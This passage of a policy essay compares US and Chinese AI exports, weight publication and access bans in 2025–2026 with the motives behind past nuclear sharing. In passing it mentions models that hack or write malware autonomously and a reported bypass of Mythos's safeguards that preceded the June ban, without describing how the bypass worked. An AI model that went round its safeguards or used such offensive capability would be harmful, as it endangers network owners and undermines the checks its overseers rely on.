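| A Chinese company's own data centre abroad | Automatic licence |
| Handing a restricted model to a foreign customer to run | Licence needed |
| Models trained on China's "core data", and advanced agents built for defence or critical infrastructure | Banned |

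The draft would also restrict the design technology behind some AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministry says it aims partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the final rules had apparently not appeared by early December. Exporters already have to register some transfers. Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so within a week and could publish their models and license them abroad. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

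Under these rules, a Chinese company could publish a model more easily than it could transfer the same model privately to one friendly government. The American Diffusion Rule similarly controlled closed weights but not published ones. Both governments seem to treat publication as a normal part of research and business, and private transfers as something that needs monitoring.

The draft makes one exception that resembles help for allies. It promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they need technology for training, sharing or making common rules. This exception depends on which organisation a country has joined, although Yuyuan Tantian presents China's rules as objective and technical and criticises the United States for sorting countries into camps. It won't be clear whether members get anything that other countries don't until China issues the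 first licences.

Together, the restrictions protect China's ability to make the next model more than they protect finished models. Beijing is holding on to AI specialists, start-ups, sensitive data and chip designs while letting companies give away their models' weights. A country that downloads Kimi K3 gets little of the tacit knowledge it would need to build a successor.

### Why China shares

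One explanation for China's open-weight models is that a weaker power gains by spreading a technology in which a stronger power leads. American AI companies need to charge high prices to cover their spending, which is harder when free models are available from abroad. Hosted access to Kimi K3 costs a third as much as access to Claude Fable 5, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The explanation also fits Kroenig's argument that weak states lose less than strong ones when a capability spreads. It explains well why Beijing might welcome open weights, but not why ByteDance keeps its models closed, even though ByteDance operates under the same government and trails the same rivals as other Chinese companies.

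The chip shortage explains more of the differences between companies. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets a model reach more users through other companies' computers than it could through Moonshot's own. Start-ups like Moonshot therefore lose little by publishing, because they couldn't have served those customers anyway. Alibaba has more to lose because it has a large cloud business, and it has kept some of its best models closed. Baidu fits this pattern less well, since it also sells cloud services but became more open. Competition from DeepSeek may have forced it to, because customers rarely pay for a closed model when a better one is free.

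Companies have also found ways to earn money from open models. Moonshot requires commercial licences for large-scale use of Kimi K3, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Such terms are still unusual, since more than 80% of the larger Chinese open models have fairly permissive licences, the Chinese news site 钛媒体 reported in *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026).

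The desire to set standards and gain influence explains the government's programmes better than it explains the companies' releases, since start-ups did not need an organisation of 29 countries to find users. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that accept open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. The example of Cursor suggests that this will be hard. The company retrained a Chinese model and sold it under another name, and its customers had no reason to adopt any Chinese rule. Training courses, cloud contracts and data centres create closer ties than a downloaded model does.

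Chinese researchers' belief in openness probably has some effect on whether companies release their models openly, as the dispute inside Alibaba suggests. Official support for the idea also predates today's models, since Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 government plan. But belief alone rarely decides the matter, since Zhipu and Baidu had researchers with similar views when their best models were closed.

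Foreign access to Chinese models may also be partly a by-product of domestic aims. Published weights let Chinese ministries, banks and the army run models offline on secret data, and they let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to popular models. But companies could achieve much of this by sharing weights privately with Chinese users, so domestic needs don't fully explain why foreigners get them too.

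On present evidence, commercial reasons best explain why Chinese companies publish model weights, and China's position behind the United States helps explain why Beijing lets them. According to Webster, being behind has another advantage, because if new models turn out to be dangerous, American companies will probably discover it first, which would give Beijing time to block a similar Chinese release.

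### Whether openness will last

If China tolerates open weights because it is behind, it should become less open as it catches up. The evidence so far is mixed. Chinese developers narrowed the gap on cyber tasks between 2025 and 2026 and still published their largest models, but Beijing meanwhile began preparing controls it could use to block such releases. Trivium China (2026) expects stronger controls on new open-source releases, based on Xi's July speech.

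However, the controls may have little to do with China catching up. Chinese officials may instead be reacting to how dangerous models have become, whichever country leads. They began discussing limits shortly after Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability alarmed them. The two explanations could be told apart if American models pulled further ahead while Chinese models kept improving. Officials who care mainly about China's relative position would then likely loosen the controls, while those who fear the models would likely keep tightening them.

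Whether Chinese companies keep publishing their models and who makes that decision are equally important evidence of motive. If Alibaba or Moonshot got plenty of chips, whether from Huawei or through the American sales that Washington now allows, and then stopped publishing without an order from Beijing, that would support the commercial explanation. If Beijing stopped a company that wanted to publish, that would point to security or to strategy against the United States. The clearest sign of a culture of openness would be a company that kept publishing its best models when it could earn more by hosting them. If Beijing closed the best models to most countries but supplied them to members of its new organisation, the most likely motive would be influence.

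Under the October draft, open releases would automatically receive a licence. An early test of that commitment may come when a Chinese company asks to publish a model that hacks as well as Mythos. A long delay would suggest that officials don't intend to keep the commitment for the most dangerous models.

### Why this makes Washington promote its own exports

The United States can't easily compete with China in open models because American companies publish much smaller ones. In most months of 2026, the largest American open model released had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one had at least 754 billion. American companies are ahead in chips and closed models, which helps explain why the Trump administration sells the two together.

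Washington also has few ways to stop other countries from using Chinese weights. It has considered putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist and making American companies that host their models liable for security breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. These measures would mostly affect users in the United States, and an Indonesian ministry that has downloaded Qwen could ignore them. To win that ministry as a customer, the United States has to offer something better than a free model that is a few months behind, and persuade the ministry that it won't cut off access again, as it did in June.

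## Whether the nuclear motives explain the AI transfers

Six motives from the nuclear cases might also explain why the United States and China share AI or withhold it. A supplier may want to keep its freedom of action, strengthen a friend against a common enemy, or avoid angering a stronger power. It may want money or the leadership of an alliance, or it may see no point in refusing what the recipient could soon build anyway. Kroenig found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most in nuclear sharing. He found no support in his data for economic explanations, but money is much harder to dismiss as a motive in the case of AI chips.

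### Freedom of action

This motive implies that the United States, which can project power almost anywhere, would deny even its friends anything that could restrict it. It would export few of its best chips, keep model weights at home and teach nobody how to train a frontier model.

The nuclear motives are consistent with the American policy on model weights, since no ally is known to have received the weights of an American frontier model. They do not explain the policy on chips. Washington approved tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips for Emirati and Saudi companies, in a region where it has bases and has just fought a war. It is unlikely to have done so if officials thought a data centre in Abu Dhabi could deter American troops.

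The June 2026 order against foreign access looks like better evidence that the United States feared for its freedom of action, because it treated friends and enemies alike. Britain spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption, and a source said there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Officials indicated they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone than for allies alone (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). A government that sorted countries by friendship would have let Britain back in first. But Fable 5 went back on sale around the world after 18 days, and a state that feared for its freedom of action would not have given in so quickly.

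In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that this was partly because officials worried that more users might leave less computing power for the government. Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). This concern about scarce capacity differs from a fear of being deterred. A month or so later, Anthropic added about 150 partners.

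Hacking offers a closer parallel to Kroenig's argument. An ally that uses Mythos to fix its software also closes security gaps that American intelligence might have wanted to exploit. No official is known to have given this as a reason for withholding the model.

China has a shorter military reach than the United States, so it should mind the spread of AI less. Kroenig argued in 2010 that Russia and China did little to stop Iran's nuclear programme because an Iranian bomb would constrain the United States far more than them. Chinese companies do publish the weights of much stronger models than American companies do. But the same motive should make China more careful near its own borders, and anyone in Taiwan or Vietnam can download the same weights as someone in Brazil.

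### A common enemy

A supplier with this motive should send chips, models and training to countries that face the same rival, and withhold them from neutral ones. The best example is the United Arab Emirates, because Washington openly cited Emirati help against Iran when it relaxed its chip controls for the country. The spread of Mythos to foreign cyber defenders also fits, since many of them face Chinese and Russian hackers. So does the early classified warning to Britain about weaknesses in encryption.

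The sales of Nvidia chips to China do not fit the nuclear motives at all. A common enemy does not guarantee access either, since British testers had to wait in September even though Britain's rivals had not changed.

The motive explains some refusals to share better than it explains sharing. South Korea is an American ally, yet the White House had Anthropic cut off the country's largest mobile carrier, SK Telecom, from Mythos over alleged ties to China, which the carrier denied. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the carrier earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. The worry concerned its parent, SK Group, whose companies have large Chinese interests. But the chipmaker SK hynix, also part of SK Group, joined the programme in the same round, and the reported request concerned only the carrier. If officials feared onward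 transfer through the parent company, they treated its companies inconsistently.

If the nuclear motive explained China's AI transfers, China would give special help to rivals of the United States, such as Russia or Iran, or to Pakistan against India. But open-weight models become available to those rivals and to the United States on the same day. No known Chinese AI programme offers anything like the bomb material China gave Pakistan, although a private transfer of model weights would be much easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

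### Pressure from a stronger power

In the nuclear cases, states that relied on a superpower's protection had a reason not to give other states nuclear help. The two main AI suppliers are the strongest powers, so this motive should directly explain little of what they do. Chinese companies have continued to publish their models despite American displeasure.

Pressure matters more for countries that hold other people's chips. The November 2026 rule threatened import restrictions against governments that let Chinese companies evade American controls. We would expect this from Kroenig's third condition, because a superpower also tries to stop others from supplying. The condition also suggests that some suppliers will hide what they do, as Norway and Britain did when they supplied heavy water to Israel. American suspicions about the Singapore company Megaspeed concern this kind of concealment.

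In the clearest case of yielding, Anthropic revoked SK Telecom's access immediately, before anyone had threatened it with export controls. A company that needs its government's permission to sell is in much the same position as a small state that needs a protector.

### Money

A government that wanted money would let its companies sell chips widely, because buyers can use them without learning how to make them. It would allow hosted access to models for anyone who pays. It would keep weights private, because a customer who has them doesn't need to pay for the model again, and it would charge for expertise.

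Most of this has happened. President Trump announced that the government would take a quarter of the proceeds from chip sales to China, and American officials mentioned investment pledges when they relaxed the rules for the UAE. The sums are also far larger than in the nuclear cases. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) reports that American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion in private investment in 2025 and that their growth depends on customers around the world. President Eisenhower estimated that the whole Dimona project cost at most $200 million.

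Money does not explain the restrictions. The June order took two new products off the market, and Anthropic was giving many of its cyber-defence partners free use of Mythos. The restrictions fit quite well with a milder version of Kroenig's position, in which states sell for profit as long as they don't think the sale harms their security.

### Leadership of an alliance

Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller argued that the superpowers offered nuclear technology to keep their followers from moving to the other side. If a leading AI state has the same motive, we should expect it to offer chips, models and training generously, especially where its rival is also making offers, and to treat its allies better than outsiders.

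Both governments have made such offers. The United States promotes its AI "stack" and set up Pax Silica, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization and promises to train thousands of people. These programmes are hard to explain otherwise, because companies could have found customers without them.

But American allies got little help from their status when a restriction hurt them. In June, European and American officials discussed a scheme for trusted partners, but Washington committed to nothing, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*. Even before the order, Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that Anthropic's cyber-defence programme had initially admitted only American participants. The November chip rule restricted Brazil and Thailand, both major non-NATO allies.

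In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman describes a trade-off between getting allies to build on American technology and the risk of sharing the most powerful parts of it. So far the United States has mostly competed for followers by offering chips and ordinary models, and has been much more cautious with the models it considers dangerous. It made a similar distinction in the 1950s between research reactors and reprocessing plants.

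### What the recipient could soon build anyway

The United States resumed nuclear sharing with Britain after Britain had built its own bombs. If the same motive explained AI transfers, the United States would share older chips and models first, and would share the most with countries that were close to making their own.

The United States tends to share older technology. China is allowed to buy Nvidia chips that are less advanced than the best ones, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 when Mythos 5.1 was already out. The abandoned Diffusion Rule did not control closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.

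The nuclear motives explain the choice of recipients much less well. The Gulf states got some of the best chips although they could not have made anything similar, and Britain regained early access to American frontier models although it had none of its own. In 1958 Congress asked what Britain could make itself, but an ally today can also download a Chinese model, so for AI it is more useful to ask what the recipient could soon get from any source.

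Officials don't always accept that argument. After the June order, about 100 security professionals wrote in an open letter that models like Mythos "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as Tom's Hardware reports. The government kept the ban for the time being.

### The cases side by side

In this table, "yes" means the motive helps explain what happened, "no" means it would have led us to expect something else, and a dash means the case doesn't test the motive. The motives apply to refusals as well as transfers.

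| Case | Freedom of action | Common enemy | Stronger power | Money | Alliance leadership | Available soon anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chips for the Gulf | No | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | No |
| Older US chips for China | Partly | No | – | Yes | No | Partly |
| US limits on chips for five countries, November 2026 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | – |
| No US frontier weights for any ally | Yes | No | – | Yes | No | Partly |
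| Mythos for foreign cyber defenders | No | Yes | – | No | Partly | Partly |
| June 2026 ban on foreign access | Partly | No | – | No | No | No |
| British testing, stopped and restored | Partly | Partly | – | – | Partly | No |
| US warning to Britain about encryption | Partly | Yes | – | – | Partly | Partly |
| Chinese open-weight models | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Chinese training and the new AI organisation | – | No | – | Partly | Yes | – |

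Money best explains the chip transfers and the way companies release models. A common enemy best explains why the United States helps others defend their networks. Freedom of action was central to Kroenig's explanation of nuclear transfers, but in AI it clearly helps explain only the refusal to share weights, which the companies' wish to protect their revenue would also explain.

None of the six motives explains the June ban well. Froman lists three competing explanations: that Anthropic had shared a model with a Korean telecom company without permission, that the administration was continuing its quarrel with Anthropic, and that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. All three concern a particular company or product rather than the allies who lost access.

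### How AI differs from a bomb

The nuclear motives may explain AI transfers poorly because sharing AI differs from sharing nuclear technology. Hatz found that researchers comparing the two technologies regularly list differences such as AI's speed of progress and the large role of private companies. Some of these differences make sharing more likely, and others make it less likely.

A supplier can withdraw hosted access, which makes sharing safer and therefore more likely. France could not take back a reactor it had supplied, but Anthropic shut down two models in an evening. However, withdrawal can be hard to target. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality at once. The risk of withdrawal also makes access less valuable to the ally. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that sovereignty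 over AI means continuity in a crisis, and that American companies can often provide this better than domestic ones. That argument works well for a war or a power failure, but in June Washington caused the interruption. Within days, Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that governments were looking for their own AI.

Civilian demand also favours sharing, because businesses want to buy frontier models. Nuclear power had civilian customers too, but a supplier could sell them a reactor and withhold the enrichment plant. With AI, the same model can write a company's software and attack a rival's network. Developers try to separate the two uses with safeguards, so the more a government trusts those safeguards, the more it can let companies sell. The June ban followed a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards.

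Private companies sell AI abroad by default unless the state stops them, whereas French ministers had to approve the nuclear help to Israel. But the state can stop a sale very quickly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal instrument used in June, a letter requiring one company to get a licence for particular products. By July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the government, rather than the developers, was choosing who received new models. OpenAI had faced no such order but still waited for official approval before launching GPT-5.6 widely, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Private ownership also limits what the state can give its allies. A president can forbid Anthropic to share its weights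 with Britain, but can't simply give Britain the weights, because they belong to Anthropic.

Governments are less willing to hand over weights because they are cheap to copy, and one careless recipient could spread them everywhere. Just Security notes that an adversary could also study the weights to build a competing model. Even hosted access leaks some capability through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The White House science office accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale" (reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*). Khan's network also copied bomb designs cheaply, but Libya still needed thousands of working centrifuges to use a design, whereas a model's weights are the finished product and need only suitable chips.

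If a lead lasts only months, the supplier loses little by sharing last year's model but may lose most of its advantage by sharing this month's, so governments should share old models more readily than new ones. This reasoning assumes that the leader's advantage stays small. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen considers whether very advanced AI could give one country new weapons or even protection against nuclear attack. Justen calls these examples speculative, but a government that took them seriously would guard even a lead of a few months.

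The last difference is the most damaging to Kroenig's theory. A bomb deters invasion, but it is unclear that an ally's AI limits its supplier in any similar way, which should make sharing easier. Kroenig lists five ways a new nuclear state hurts a strong one, and the loss of influence over allies applies best to AI. An ally with its own frontier model would not need to ask Washington for access, much as an ally with its own arsenal relies less on American protection. The United States therefore has a reason to sell access to models rather than share the means of making them, even if it never expects to fight the ally.

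### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Justen distinguishes two things that are often both called "sharing". Benefit-sharing gives another state something useful, such as money, medical technology or monitored use of a model, without much changing the balance of power between it and the supplier. Power-sharing strengthens the recipient enough to change that balance, for example by giving it frontier weights, offensive military technology or a veto over how the supplier develops AI. Justen admits that the line is fuzzy, since a very large payment that nobody can take back begins to look like power.

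Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. The American chip deals provide resources and the hosted models provide access, but profits have mostly flowed from foreign customers to American companies.

A supplier can also adjust how much access it gives. It could offer a narrow model for medicine instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations old. It could also monitor each request or limit how many copies run at once. A Chicago Policy Review article predicts that the United States will end up with tiers of this kind, in which allies get good but delayed and revocable versions, as they sometimes have with military equipment. The maker of a hosted model can change the model's behavior every week, whereas a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once delivered.

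By this standard, nearly everything the United States has shared in AI is a benefit. The exception is large, locally owned clusters of chips, which could let a country train strong models itself. American conditions on ownership and customers seem designed to make even these clusters more like a benefit.

Justen thinks a state would have to share power to get something very large in return, such as another country's promise to give up its own advanced AI programme. NATO made a modest version of that bargain when it gave West Germany a part in nuclear planning, which left the country with less reason to build a bomb. The United States has little reason to offer its allies power, because it has not publicly asked them to give up frontier AI and few of them have a programme that would be worth sharing power to stop.

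Justen mentions the risk that countries expecting a reward for slowing down may speed up first so that they have something to trade. British leaders learned in 1958 that a successful weapons programme could help them in a negotiation.

A promise to share also has to be believable. Justen points out that benefits the supplier can easily revoke, such as hosted access, depend more on trust, and suggests treaties, outside verification and penalties agreed in advance. After the events of June, an American promise of uninterrupted access would probably need measures like these.

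### A joint project with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal for going further, a jointly funded American and allied project to build frontier AI. Governments and companies would first pay for a pilot, build a cluster with the next generation of chips and train one frontier model on it. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster every year or two and eventually merge the remaining private and national projects into the joint one.

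Belfield's main argument is cost. In 2024 a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million, and if past trends continued, it would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The cluster needed for such a run typically costs about ten times as much. Allies could share the cost and contribute what the United States lacks. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold essential parts of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and France, Canada and Scandinavia could supply electricity.

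The model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that pay more get more technology and earlier access. The clusters would stand in the United States under American security. Users in member countries could then reach the finished model in one of two ways:

- The project could host the model centrally and let users in every member country send it requests.
- It could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users.

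Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations, with inspections to prevent anyone from diverting it. The comparison makes the plan look slightly safer than it is, because a power station would have to enrich its fuel further to make a bomb, whereas a licensed agency would already have the complete model.

Even this plan stops short of full sharing. Belfield thinks voting would risk deadlock or an American defeat, so the US government would make the final decisions and consult the others, who could always leave. In Justen's terms, the hosted option shares benefits and the licensed option shares some power. Full sharing would mean that an ally had the weights, enough chips to train a successor, people who knew how to do it, and a real vote on what to build and release. The 1943 Quebec Agreement came closer in one respect, since it gave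 Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. (Belfield writes that the Manhattan Project gave allies no part in decisions, which overlooks that veto.)

None of the known American or Chinese AI deals up to December 2026 offers an ally anything like this, probably because the leaders don't need to. Belfield's case for pooling money depends on costs outgrowing what companies can pay, and private investors are still paying. The United States can also get foreign capital through chip sales and investment pledges without giving anyone a vote.

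Allies have some leverage, but using it would have drawbacks. They could build a rival project around Dutch and East Asian chip technology. Belfield doubts the project would survive if Washington threatened to withdraw its military protection from East Asia. According to Chicago Policy Review, the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the harder it tries to reproduce the supplier's work at home.

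The other obstacle is security, because every partner gives spies another target. Belfield links this worry to the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. Existing intelligence partnerships show that allies can meet strict American standards. But such standards would require AI companies to vet staff and restrict their travel, which many would resist.

Belfield scores private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. The scores are one author's judgement, but the low feasibility score looks right so far. China has even less reason to make such an offer, because its companies already publish many of their models and it has too few chips to supply a partner with a large cluster.

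### How much the test can show

Kroenig's data covered fourteen pairs of states, six suppliers and fifty years, and his results still depended on a few cases. The AI record has two suppliers, and most of the cases in the table date from 2025 and 2026. The same few officials and companies appear in many of these cases, so the table's entries do not amount to ten independent observations.

Most of the American evidence comes from the Trump administration, which has made individual deals in which investment and wartime help count for more than they did under Biden. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule offered countries more chips in return for better security. Money might therefore look less important under another president. Another president might also have exempted Britain in June, though the rush to withdraw the models could have led to the same order.

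The reversals in American policy are a more basic problem for the nuclear explanation. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the policy volatile when the government lifted the June ban, and the policy changed again in September and October. Britain asked for an exemption in June and didn't get one, but by October, after more lobbying, its testers had regained early access. Britain's enemies and alliance stayed the same over those four months, and it came no closer to having a frontier model of its own. Constant motives can't explain why the American answer changed, so part of the explanation must be something that changed faster, such as a new model's abilities, a reported flaw in its safeguards, or which official was making the decision.
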